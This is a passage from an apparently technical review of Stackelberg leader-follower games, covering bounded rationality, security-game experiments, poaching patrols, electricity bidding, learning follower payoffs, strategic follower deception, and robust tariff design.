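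Allowing approximate equilibria can change the answer even when an exact equilibrium exists. In another of their examples, two followers choose how much effort to make, and their shared payoff rises towards 1 as both efforts grow, without reaching it. If either makes any effort, the other can always gain by making more, so the only exact equilibrium is for both to do nothing. A leader who plans for that expects a payoff of 4. But the followers earn nothing in that equilibrium and almost 1 if they both work very hard. For any ε, working hard enough is an approximate equilibrium. The leader's original choice then yields about 0, and the most a cautious leader can count on is 1.

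Planning for the worst equilibrium is the right approach for a safety check, but it isn't yet practical for large problems. Li and colleagues' theory covers policies that unfold continuously over time, and they call applying it to the general leader-follower problem heuristic because the technical conditions are unlikely to hold. According to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018), both the optimistic and the pessimistic problem are hard even to approximate with only two followers, as a later section explains.

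### When the best response is unique

The modeller can ignore ties if every policy has exactly one best response. The simplest way to ensure this is a strictly convex cost, which means that the choice halfway between any two different choices always costs less than the average of their two costs. Two choices then can't tie for best, because the one halfway between them would be better than both. The rival firm in the tobacco example and the French households in the model by Bulaich Mehamdi and colleagues have unique responses for this reason. The households in the Hungarian case study have a fixed value for each kWh in each hour, so several of their choices can tie for best.

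In finite games, the follower's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of its actions, so ties are normal. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) shows that ties can disappear if the follower is risk-averse. Suppose a government sets subsidies and an investor divides money between a wind farm and a solar farm. The wind farm pays 1 in a windy year and 0 in a sunny one, the solar farm does the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. An investor who cares only about the average payoff is indifferent among all divisions, but a risk-averse investor strictly prefers an even split, which pays 1/2 for certain.

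Sinha's main example of such a preference is entropic utility, which values a random reward X at

−(1/θ) × log(the expected value of e^(−θX)),

where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 1, putting everything into one farm is worth 0.38 and splitting the money is worth 0.5.

Sinha proves that the best response is unique, and changes continuously with the leader's policy, under two conditions:

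- *Strict concavity modulo translations*: if the rewards from two choices differ by anything other than a fixed amount, a blend of them is worth strictly more than the average of their separate values.
- *Active-tie independence*: among the actions that are in contention, no two different blends pay exactly the same in every circumstance.

Under these conditions the optimistic and pessimistic values coincide, and the leader has a policy that achieves that shared value. Entropic utility always satisfies the concavity condition, but some popular risk measures don't, including conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes.

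Risk aversion wouldn't break the tie in the two-target game. At c = 2/3 the attacker expects a payoff of 2 from either target whatever the weather or the traffic, so neither target is riskier, and active-tie independence fails. Sinha gives a similar example in which the leader's best result requires the follower to mix two actions equally. At every nearby policy with a unique response, the follower chooses one action or the other, so the leader can't induce the mixture.

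A modeller can also make the follower's best response unique by adding a small quadratic cost to the follower's problem. If the model gave the Hungarian households a slight dislike of running everything in one hour, it would predict a single schedule for each group, and the optimistic and pessimistic profits would be equal. But a household that departed from that schedule would lose only a tiny fraction of a cent, so the retailer could still lose its profit.

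## Participants who do not respond optimally

People often miss small differences in payoff and sometimes miss large ones. Suppose the patrol in the two-target security game is at A 70 per cent of the time (c = 0.7). The attacker then expects 2.1 from attacking B and 1.8 from attacking A. If he attacks A anyway, he gives up only 0.3, but the defender's expected loss rises from 0.7 to 3.

He might pick A because he chooses carelessly, because he misjudges the payoffs or the odds, or because he is wrong about where the patrol goes. The cause matters to a policy-maker because explaining a tariff more clearly helps households that have misread it, but does little for households that can't be bothered to work out the cheapest hour.

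### Choosing with error

The standard model of careless choice is *quantal response*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, apply it to an attacker who picks target i with probability

q(i) = e^(λU(i)) / (e^(λU(1)) + … + e^(λU(n))).

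U(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, and λ measures how careful he is. If λ is zero, he picks a target at random. As λ grows, his choice approaches the best response. When λ is positive, the lower a target's expected payoff, the less likely he is to choose it.

With two targets, only the difference between the payoffs matters. At c = 0.7 and λ = 1, an attack on B is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely as an attack on A. The attacker therefore hits A 43 per cent of the time, and the defender's average loss is 1.68 instead of 0.70.

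| λ | Chance of an attack on A at c = 0.7 | Loss at c = 0.7 | Best c against this attacker | Loss at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.85 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 18% | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Best response | 0% | 0.70 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

An attacker who picks blindly is easy to deal with, because the patrol can stay at A and the attacks on B do little harm. The moderately careful attacker with λ = 1 is the hardest in the table. No schedule keeps the average loss against him below 0.8, the limit in the earlier examples. The worst-case schedule, c = 10/11, loses 0.91 whatever the attacker does, and knowing exactly how this attacker behaves lets the defender improve on that by less than a thousandth.

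The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If an analyst multiplies every payoff by ten and keeps λ the same, the model describes a much more careful attacker. An estimate of λ from one game is therefore hard to use in another.

Quantal response also prevents a verifier from ruling out an attack on A, because it gives every action a nonzero probability. The verifier can still prove claims about averages and probabilities.

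### Misjudging payoffs and probabilities

Other models assume that the attacker still maximizes something, but change what he maximizes. Yang and colleagues tried prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less to them than the one before.

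At c = 0.7 an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time at A and 70 per cent of the time at B. With the usual parameters of the theory, the attacker treats these chances as if they were 32 and 53 per cent. The riskier attack on A therefore looks better to the attacker than the attack on B until c reaches about 0.73. A defender who plans for a calculating attacker and sets c = 0.7 would lose 3 on average against this attacker.

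Yang and colleagues also adjusted quantal response by giving extra weight to the least guarded target, because people are drawn to the option that looks most certain to succeed. *Subjective-utility quantal response* (SUQR) changes the formula more radically. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replace the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

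perceived value of a target = w₁ × coverage probability + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

People may well use rough rules like this one, even though a probability should multiply a payoff rather than be added to it. Nguyen and colleagues cite older psychological research in which simple sums predicted as well as complicated models. Their first set of weights was −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, with λ fixed at 1. An extra ten percentage points of coverage therefore deters attackers about as much as a reward that is 2.7 points lower.

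If attackers in the two-target game followed this rule, only 6 per cent of them would hit A at c = 0.7, and the loss would be 0.83. Ordinary quantal response with λ = 1 put the share at 43 per cent. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* combines the two ideas and predicts better than SUQR alone. It also reports that people distort probabilities, though not in the way prospect theory describes.

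### Seeing only part of the policy

A real attacker has to learn the schedule by watching. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, model this with *anchoring*. People who know nothing about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely, and they are slow to give up that assumption once evidence comes in. If the leader plays one of n actions with probability x, the follower perceives

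x′ = α/n + (1 − α)x,

where α is close to 1 for someone who has seen very little and close to 0 for a patient observer. With α = 0.25, an attacker perceives c = 0.7 as 0.65. That is below the switching point of 2/3, so he attacks A and the defender loses 3, although he has made no error in his arithmetic. The patrol would have to be at A more than 72 per cent of the time to send him to B.

Pita and colleagues preferred anchoring to a model in which the attacker updates his beliefs correctly after each observation, because psychologists had found more support for anchoring and because the police don't know which days anyone was watching.

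An observer with no such bias can still be misled by chance. Suppose the attacker counts the days on which the patrol was at A and acts on the proportion he sees. At c = 0.7, he attacks A 35 per cent of the time after ten days of watching and still 22 per cent of the time after a hundred, because 0.7 is so close to the switching point. At c = 0.8, the corresponding figures are 12 per cent and well under 1 per cent.

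Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, study followers who learn in this way. They show, for several kinds of game, that the leader's disadvantage compared with a fully observed policy is at most proportional to 1/√k after k interactions, so halving the bound takes four times as many observations. The bound also shrinks as the policy becomes less random, and a deterministic policy has no disadvantage after one interaction.

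A leader may therefore do better with a policy that is slightly worse in theory but easier to learn. Karabag and colleagues tested this with people in a driving simulator who repeatedly met an autonomous car. The car got better results with less random strategies, even though these would have been suboptimal if people had known the car's strategy in advance. The argument is strongest for leaders who want participants to understand their policy, such as a retailer setting a tariff. It is weaker for patrols, because attackers can exploit one that becomes too predictable.

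### Guarding against every near-best response

A verifier can also assume only that participants' mistakes reduce their own payoffs by a limited amount, without explaining why they make them. A *δ-best response* is an action whose payoff to the follower is within δ of the best available. The leader then plans for whichever δ-best response is worst for the leader. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) call the result a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*.

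In the two-target game, B beats A by 3c − 6(1 − c) = 9c − 6. The model can therefore exclude an attack on A only once 9c − 6 exceeds δ, which means that c must be above (6 + δ)/9:

| δ | Coverage of A at which the model excludes an attack on A | Guaranteed average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.18 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For any larger δ, the defender may as well use the worst-case schedule. A loss limit of 0.8 is therefore safe against attackers who would give up as much as 1.2, half their expected payoff from B at c = 0.8.

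If the response set includes actions that are exactly δ worse than the best, an optimal policy may not exist, just as in the pessimistic problem. Gan and colleagues exclude those actions and prove that a robust equilibrium then always exists. The coverage in each row of the table excludes A under their definition, and any slightly higher coverage excludes it under both definitions.

One advantage of δ is that it covers all the causes of error at once. At c = 0.8 the attacker still prefers B if his estimate of the coverage is up to 13 percentage points too low. He also prefers B if an uncovered A is worth anything less than 12 to him, when the analyst thought it was worth 6. (These are separate allowances, and an attacker who made both errors would use them up sooner.)

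The protection also need not reduce the leader's payoff much. Gan and colleagues prove this with the mixing argument that defenders of the optimistic assumption use to break ties. Here the second policy must make the desired response better for the follower than every other action by at least Δ. If the leader uses this policy with probability δ/Δ, every other action becomes at least δ worse for the follower than the desired response. They call the largest Δ achievable for every follower action the *inducibility gap*.

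If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader gives up at most δ/Δ. In the two-target game, Δ is 3 and the second policy always keeps the patrol at A. The mixture therefore has c = 2/3 + δ/9, which is the schedule in the table. The general bound is very loose here. For δ = 0.3, the bound on the increase in the defender's loss is 1, while the actual increase is 0.03.

The leader's loss is guaranteed to be small only while δ is below Δ. Beyond that point, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly as δ rises. The loss can also grow faster in other kinds of problem. *Stackelberg Risk Preference Design* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) examines a contract in which the agent's response may be suboptimal by up to ε. A pessimistic employer's revenue falls by at most an amount proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small.

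The optimistic policy and the worst-case policy may both fail to be robust. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall short of the robust policy by at least a quarter of the full range of payoffs. Finding the robust policy can be hard, as a later section explains.

A fixed δ also has an abrupt edge, because the model offers no protection against an attacker who gives up slightly more than δ. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, published in 2012, replace the edge with a sliding scale. Their algorithm, MATCH, requires that if the attacker departs from his best response, the extra harm to the defender is at most β times what the attacker gives up. In the two-target game this means

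10(1 − c) − c ≤ β(9c − 6).

With β = 1, c must be at least 0.8. An attacker who goes to A then gives up 1.2, and the defender loses 2 instead of 0.8, which is also 1.2 more. With β = 0, MATCH gives the worst-case schedule, and with a very large β it gives the ordinary optimistic solution. MATCH limits the damage from every attack, but the average loss can still exceed 0.8 if enough attackers choose A.

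### Human attackers in the laboratory

Tambe's group tested these ideas with a computer game based on Los Angeles airport. A player sees eight doors, with guards behind three of them. Each door has a reward for getting through and a penalty for meeting a guard. The player chooses one door, and the researchers score the guard schedule by how well the defender does against all the players.

In 2010, Pita and colleagues tested six ways to schedule guards against 218 human players in 2,960 games. The games used four sets of payoffs and four conditions that differed in how much of the schedule a player could observe. DOBSS, the program behind the airport's ARMOR system, assumes that players are perfectly rational, and it sometimes did worse than simple baselines such as equal probabilities. A new program, COBRA, combined anchoring with protection against near-best responses and beat the existing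 methods by a statistically significant margin.

Yang and colleagues then ran a similar game with online workers, who saw the exact coverage probabilities. Schedules based on quantal response beat COBRA's. MATCH beat quantal response in a much larger experiment with 363 players and 8,823 games. Pita and colleagues paid each player $1.50 plus 15 cents per point in a sample of the games. They excluded anyone who missed an obviously best door in two test rounds.

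The larger experiment also showed how poorly quantal response described the players. A statistical test rejected its predictions for 83 of 100 new sets of payoffs. To check whether a bad estimate of λ explained this, the researchers took 15 of the cases that MATCH had won and fitted λ separately to each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, MATCH still won 8 cases and the other 7 had no clear winner, and the test rejected the quantal predictions in all 15.

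Nguyen and colleagues tested subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) in experiments with 547 players and 11,102 games. They had fitted its three weights to data from 33 players in ten earlier games. SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test on 51 of 100 other payoff sets, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the formula reduced SUQR's total to 44.

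They then compared schedules on 22 payoff sets, chosen so that the methods would recommend clearly different schedules. The players included 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who stood in for real adversaries. The table counts statistically significant results and includes the earlier win for MATCH.

| Comparison | Players | Wins for the first method | No clear difference | Wins for the second |
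|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH against quantal response | Online workers | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against MATCH | Intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 doors, old weights | Online workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 doors, new weights | Online workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| SUQR against an improved MATCH | Online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |

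The experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a best-fitting λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, on payoffs between −10 and 10. But SUQR's schedules still beat DOBSS's against the experts in all 22 cases, and the difference was significant in 19. This is the strongest laboratory evidence against assuming perfect rationality, because trained people who knew the exact odds still didn't choose as that assumption predicts.

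SUQR's advantage over MATCH is less robust. It was smaller against the experts and in the game with 24 doors, where the old weights no longer fitted well. It recovered once the researchers refitted the weights to 388 choices from that game. The improved MATCH in the last row uses SUQR's perceived values to measure the attacker's sacrifice, and uses SUQR to choose β. Its results were close to SUQR's, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better description of what attackers care about.

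Most of these experiments told players the coverage probabilities and both sides' payoffs, which police cannot expect real attackers to know. They also compared average results, which do not show MATCH's main advantage, a limit on the harm from each possible mistake.

### Poachers and ranger patrols

Tambe's group later applied the approach to wildlife protection, where participants act often and leave traces. In PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), rangers are the leader and poachers, who decide where to set snares, are the followers. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Deploying PAWS*, describe its regular use for planning foot patrols in Southeast Asia. Much of the work went into accounting for terrain, because rangers can't follow a route planned without regard for ridges and rivers.

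*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 behaviour models using years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A group of decision trees, which sort locations by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted poaching better than models of the quantal response family. In a one-month field test, rangers sent to places chosen using the trees found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) reports larger field tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, which also supported the predictions of where poaching was likely.

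These tests are better evidence than an online game because the participants are real poachers with a lot at stake. However, they mainly test whether a model can find poaching under roughly the existing patrols. A leader also needs to know where poachers will go after the patrols change. Lucas's objection applies here too, since good forecasts under the old policy don't show that a model will forecast well under a new one. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* similarly criticizes models fitted to past attacks for not allowing for attackers who adapt after a success or a failure.

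### Bidders in the Texas electricity market

Electricity markets allow a more direct test, because researchers can estimate a generator's costs and observe its rivals' offers. They can then calculate its most profitable offer and compare that with the one it made. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) did this for the Texas spot market in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*. Firms with a lot of output at stake came close to the profit-maximizing benchmark. Smaller firms passed up profitable sales because their offers were much too steep, meaning that they offered too little extra output as the price rose.

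The amount at stake probably explains much of the difference. Bidding well requires analysts and software, and a small firm may not earn enough in the market to justify the expense. Its bids can then be a poor response to the market even if its decision not to hire more analysts makes sense.

Hortaçsu, Luco, Puller and Zhu (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, measured these differences with a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which firms differ in how many steps ahead they think. The least sophisticated firms don't reason about their rivals at all, and each of the others responds to rivals it believes are less sophisticated. Larger firms reasoned at higher levels. The researchers also calculated that a merger could make the market more efficient by putting a small firm's plants under better bidders, even though the merger increases concentration.

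Yang and colleagues left this kind of reasoning out of their security models, because an attacker who has seen the schedule doesn't need to guess what the defender will do. With several followers, each still has to guess what the others will do.

Unsophisticated bidders can make an otherwise effective rule fail. In the 100 MW market, requiring the large generator to offer at least 61 MW kept the price at €20, but only because its rivals offered all 40 MW of their €20 capacity. If cautious rivals offer just 30 MW, the large generator can offer 69 MW, which satisfies the rule but leaves the market one megawatt short of €20 power and raises the price to €60. A regulator whose model assumed that the small firms offer all their capacity would have approved the rule.

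### Language models as followers

Software agents will increasingly choose tariffs, place bids and schedule appliances for their owners. Tests of language models in simple games don't support the assumption that these agents will reliably play best responses, although that assumption would simplify verification.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but badly in a coordination game where the sensible response was to take turns. It could predict the other player's alternating moves, but it acted on this prediction only when the researchers asked it to state the prediction before choosing. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested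 22 models. Models trained to reason at length did best in most games, but larger models weren't always better. Some models chose differently when given a persona with particular demographic traits.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The sensitivity to instructions is still a reason for caution. If two households use the same model with different prompts, a verifier may have to treat them as different followers. Many households that share a model and a prompt could also make the same mistake in the same hour, whereas quantal response models usually assume that people's errors are independent.

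### A fitted model or a bound

There is good laboratory evidence that a fitted behaviour model usually predicts average results better than the assumption of perfect rationality. But the model gives no bound on its error once the policy moves outside the data it was fitted to. The optimizer can make this worse because it removes guards from places where the model predicts few attacks. Pita and colleagues point out that the defender's losses can be severe if many attackers choose such a place anyway.

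In the two-target game, the predicted loss can depend heavily on the choice of model. At c = 0.75, SUQR with the online workers' weights predicts an average loss of 0.79, so the schedule meets a limit of 0.8. Quantal response with λ = 1 predicts a loss of 1.31 from the same schedule. Both are plausible models of people in security games, and neither set of parameters comes from this game.

A δ-bound, which a later section uses in proofs, avoids the disagreement by covering every response whose payoff to the follower is less than δ below the best available, whatever the reason. But the analyst must justify the value of δ, and the guarantee is of little use if participants often give up more than that. Where payoffs are in money and participants' past choices are on record, as in Texas, the analyst can measure how much they have given up before. But they may make larger mistakes if a new policy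 confuses them. The next section covers the separate problem of estimating what participants want.

Such records seldom exist for attackers, so the justification again has to come from a behaviour model. At c = 0.8, the defender is safe if no attacker gives up 1.2 or more. Quantal response with the intelligence experts' λ of 0.91 predicts that about a quarter of attackers would give up that much to attack A, raising the average loss to 1.10. SUQR with weights fitted to the same experts predicts that fewer than 1% would.

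## Estimating participants' objectives, and participants who mislead the estimate

A follower's best response depends on its payoffs, which the leader rarely knows. The leader can estimate them by asking experts, as the airport police did, by inferring them from participants' past choices, which researchers call *inverse game theory*, or by trying several policies and watching how participants respond to each.

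Inferring participants' objectives from their behaviour suits leaders who observe a lot of it. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop that sees what people buy at different prices but not how much they value the goods.

### What a choice reveals about payoffs

Suppose the defender in the two-target game doesn't know that an uncovered A is worth 6 to the attacker and an uncovered B is worth 3. It sets c = 0.7, and the attacker goes to B. If he always plays a best response, A is worth at most 2.33 times as much to him as B. The defender learns nothing more by repeating this schedule, because he will go to B every time. If he attacks A at c = 0.6, A must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as B. By trying schedules in between, the defender can get closer to the true ratio of 2, and therefore to the switching point of 2/3.

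But no schedule will reveal the size of the payoffs, because an attacker who gains 600 and 300 makes the same choices as one who gains 6 and 3. The search is also harder in larger games, where an action may be the best response to only a narrow range of policies. Wu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the number of trials can grow exponentially in the worst case.

An attacker who makes mistakes gives away more. Under quantal response, the logarithm of the odds between two targets equals λ times the difference between their payoffs. With λ = 1, 57 per cent of attacks go to B at c = 0.7, so B must be worth about 0.3 more than A under that schedule. At c = 0.5, 82 per cent of attacks go to A, so A must be worth about 1.5 more. Writing a and b for the values of an uncovered A and B, the defender has two equations:

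- 0.7b − 0.3a = 0.3
- 0.5a − 0.5b = 1.5.

The solution is a = 6 and b = 3. Wu and colleagues prove that this method works in any finite game. If the leader knows the response probabilities exactly, it needs only as many policies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has.

In practice, the leader sees single choices and has to estimate the response probabilities from them. The number of observations it needs is proportional to m/(ρε²), apart from a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of leader actions, ε is the permitted error and ρ is the probability of the rarest response. Learning about rare responses therefore takes many observations. At c = 0, for example, the attacker picks B about once in 400 attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a leader who keeps seeing the same response should mix its current policy with another one. At c = 0.5, the attacker picks B 18 per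 cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the leader knows λ. Wu and colleagues cite laboratory estimates from 4 to 16, for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the same data, the lowest estimate implies payoff differences four times as large as the highest does. The switching point is a safer estimate, because an indifferent attacker divides his attacks equally whatever λ is. Noisy choices therefore identify a participant's best response more reliably than the amount he would lose by choosing something else, which is the quantity a δ-bound requires.

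Wu and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic games, because the relevant data on human players were proprietary. Some tests used ten million responses. A retailer could collect that many hourly meter readings from 1,000 homes in about 14 months, but an airport could not observe that many attacks.

A leader that assumes a perfectly rational follower can also choose a policy that loses heavily when the follower makes mistakes. In an example from the same paper, a follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A rational follower always takes the better action, and the leader then earns 0.9 from its first policy and 1.1 from its second. If the follower takes the worse action, the leader gains 100 under the first policy and loses 99 under the second. With λ = 8, the follower takes the worse action 31 per cent of the time, so on average the leader earns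 about 32 from the first policy and loses about 30 from the second.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) sets up a similar problem for leaders and followers who choose a value from a continuous range, such as a price, instead of an action from a list.

### Learning about several unknown types

The participants may also differ from round to round. Earlier research on this problem assumed that the leader knew the payoffs of every possible follower type. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*. In each round, the leader commits to a policy, a follower type is drawn at random, and that follower plays a best response. The paper measures the leader's *regret*, which is how much less it earns in total than it would have earned by using the best policy from the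 start.

If the leader sees only the followers' actions, regret can grow exponentially with L, the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. Bollini and colleagues prove that for any learning method there is a game, with only a few actions and types, in which regret is at least proportional to 2^(2L). With 32-bit payoffs, 2^(2L) is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. In the games used in the proof, the only profitable policies lie in one of a vast number of small regions, and the followers' responses don't reveal which one until the leader tries a policy in it.

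This is a worst case, and few real markets are likely to resemble it. A policy that works only within such a tiny region would have little practical use, since a policy-maker could hardly implement it precisely enough. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a leader will learn quickly from actions alone.

The leader does much better if it also learns each follower's type after the round. Bollini and colleagues give a method whose regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. It works in stages:

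1. Use any policy still under consideration for a while, and count how often each type appears. Set rare types aside for now.
2. Work out which policies lead each common type to choose each action.
3. Discard the policies that are clearly worse than the best one found, halve the permitted error and start again.

The √T result holds for a fixed number of leader actions. Regret can grow exponentially with that number, and earlier work showed that this growth is unavoidable even with a single type. The proof also assumes that the type probabilities never change, and that followers play exact best responses and break ties in the leader's favour.

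A retailer may know which customers have an electric car, which is close to observing their type. Police may learn an attacker's identity only after the attack, if at all.

### Followers who pretend to have other payoffs

These learning methods also assume that followers respond honestly. But a follower who knows that the leader is learning can act as if its payoffs were different, so that the leader commits to a policy that suits the follower.

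In the two-target game, the attacker would like the patrol to stay near A while he attacks B. He can arrange this by pretending to care more about A than he does. The table shows which schedule the defender would learn if he kept up various pretences:

| Gains from A and B that the attacker imitates | Schedule the defender learns | Target he attacks | His real payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
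| 6 and 3 (the truth) | c = 2/3 | B | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 and 2 | c = 0.80 | B | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 and 1 | c = 10/11 | B | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| 19 and 1 | c = 0.95 | A | 0.30 | 0.50 |

To imitate gains of 10 and 1, he keeps attacking A in every trial until its coverage reaches 10/11. Exaggerating further backfires, because the defender then does best by guarding A very heavily and letting him attack there, and he has to attack A to be consistent with the gains he is imitating.

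The attacker does best by pretending that its gains equal the defender's losses of 10 and 1, so the defender believes the game is zero-sum and adopts its worst-case schedule. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, prove that misleading the defender into a worst-case schedule is always optimal for the attacker in the standard security game. The defender could have computed that schedule without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

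*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite games and shows that a follower can compute its best fake payoffs efficiently. If the leader learns only from best responses, the follower can steer it to any outcome that gives the leader at least its worst-case value. One way is to threaten to answer every other policy with the response that hurts the leader most.

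That worst-case value protects the leader only while the follower keeps up the pretence. Gan, Guo and colleagues exclude the possibility that he drops it, because the change would alert the defender. But the alert comes too late if a single attack is enough. An attacker who went to B in every trial could persuade the defender to leave A unguarded, then attack A once, gaining 6 while the defender loses 10.

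Both papers also leave out what a follower loses by lying. In a trial at c = 0.8, the attacker gets 1.2 from A when he could have had 2.4 from B. Each later attack under the schedule he wants brings him only 0.73 more than honesty would, so he needs about two of them to make up for one such trial. A follower must also be large enough to affect the estimate. One household among thousands can't change a tariff by running its dishwasher at odd hours, but a large generator might well change a rule by bidding to mislead the regulator's analysts.

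A follower's deception can even help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation. The leader then commits to cooperating, the follower cooperates too, to maintain the pretence, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

### Making honesty pay

A leader can discourage lies by announcing in advance how it will use what it learns. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker's gains are either 6 and 3 or 10 and 1. It commits to c = 2/3 if he behaves like the first type, and to c = 0.9 if he behaves like the second. At c = 0.9 an attacker of the second type prefers A, so an attacker of the first type who imitates him must also attack A. The imitator then gets only 0.6, when he would have got 2 by behaving honestly. Under this commitment, the defender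 loses 1.0 instead of 0.91 to a genuine attacker of the second type, but it can reduce the difference by moving c closer to 10/11.

The defender has deliberately broken a tie against itself, the opposite of what the optimistic solution does. Gan, Xu and colleagues use the same device against poachers whose gains depend on black-market prices. In their example, a poacher who stands to gain a lot in one area behaves like one who doesn't. If the defender ignores this, its average payoff is 0. Breaking one tie against itself lowers its payoff against the second type of poacher by 0.005 but removes the first type's reason to lie, raising the average to 0.2475.

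A longer list of types gives the attacker more types to imitate, such as the one with gains of 8 and 2, so the defender has to set its responses to all the types together. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that sets these responses so that honesty is the best choice for every type on the list. For each type, the algorithm considers the defender's payoff as a share of what the defender would get from honest attackers, and it maximizes the lowest of these shares.

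They also propose a simpler method for cases where the defender can't list the types. At a tie, the defender randomizes which target it nudges the attacker towards, favouring the one that does it less harm. An honest attacker doesn't mind, because the tied targets are equally good for him. But an attacker who imitates gains of 10 and 1 would be sent to A half the time, and his average payoff would be 1.64, less than the 2 he gets from honesty. (This assumes that he has no other type to imitate.)

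In randomly generated games, the defender usually lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss became large when Gan, Guo and colleagues added an attacker type with interests exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types then imitated him. The best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. The games with this type are probably the better guide to security problems, since it is an obvious type to include.

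### Planning for a range of payoffs

A leader can also plan for every set of payoffs it considers possible, without estimating the true one. Suppose the defender knows only that an uncovered A is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to the attacker as an uncovered B. The attacker's switching point then lies between 0.6 and 0.75. If c is slightly above 0.75, he attacks B in every case and the loss is about 0.75, so the schedule meets the limit of 0.8.

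This is a *robust bilevel* model, in which the response set contains every action that is a best response for some payoffs in the permitted range. *Robust bilevel optimization* (Kis, Kovács and Mészáros, 2025) applies the idea to electricity tariffs. The retailer knows how much electricity its customers need and when they can use it, but only a range for the value they place on each hour. It wants the tariff with the highest guaranteed profit, even if customers who are indifferent between responses choose the one least profitable for the retailer.

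In their small example, a customer needs one unit of electricity in one of three periods. The unit costs the retailer 1 in the first or second period and 100 in the third, and no price may exceed 10. The customer values the third period at 6. The customer's values for the first two periods each lie between 0 and 10 and add up to at least 10.

Suppose the retailer charges 10 in every period and checks only the extreme cases, in which the customer values the first two periods at 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 10 and 10. The customer avoids the third period each time, and the retailer earns 9. But a customer who values both of the first two periods at 5 picks the third, and the retailer loses 90. Charging slightly less than 9 in the first two periods prevents this and guarantees a profit of almost 8. A verifier who tests a policy only in the extreme cases can therefore approve one that fails for values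 in between.

The algorithm of Kis and colleagues finds such cases systematically:

1. Keep a short list of possible customer preferences, and find the best tariff for that list.
2. Search the whole range for the customer response that would hurt the retailer most under this tariff.
3. Stop if the result is no worse than the list predicted. Otherwise, add preferences that produce the harmful response and return to step 1.

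To make sure the process ends, the algorithm draws new preferences from a slightly enlarged range. If z is the highest profit that any tariff can guarantee or approach, the result falls short of z by at most ε(|z| + 1), and a small enough enlargement makes ε as small as the retailer likes. Kis and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing the enlargement in advance, but they calculate an upper bound on z after each run, so the retailer can see how far from optimal its tariff might be.

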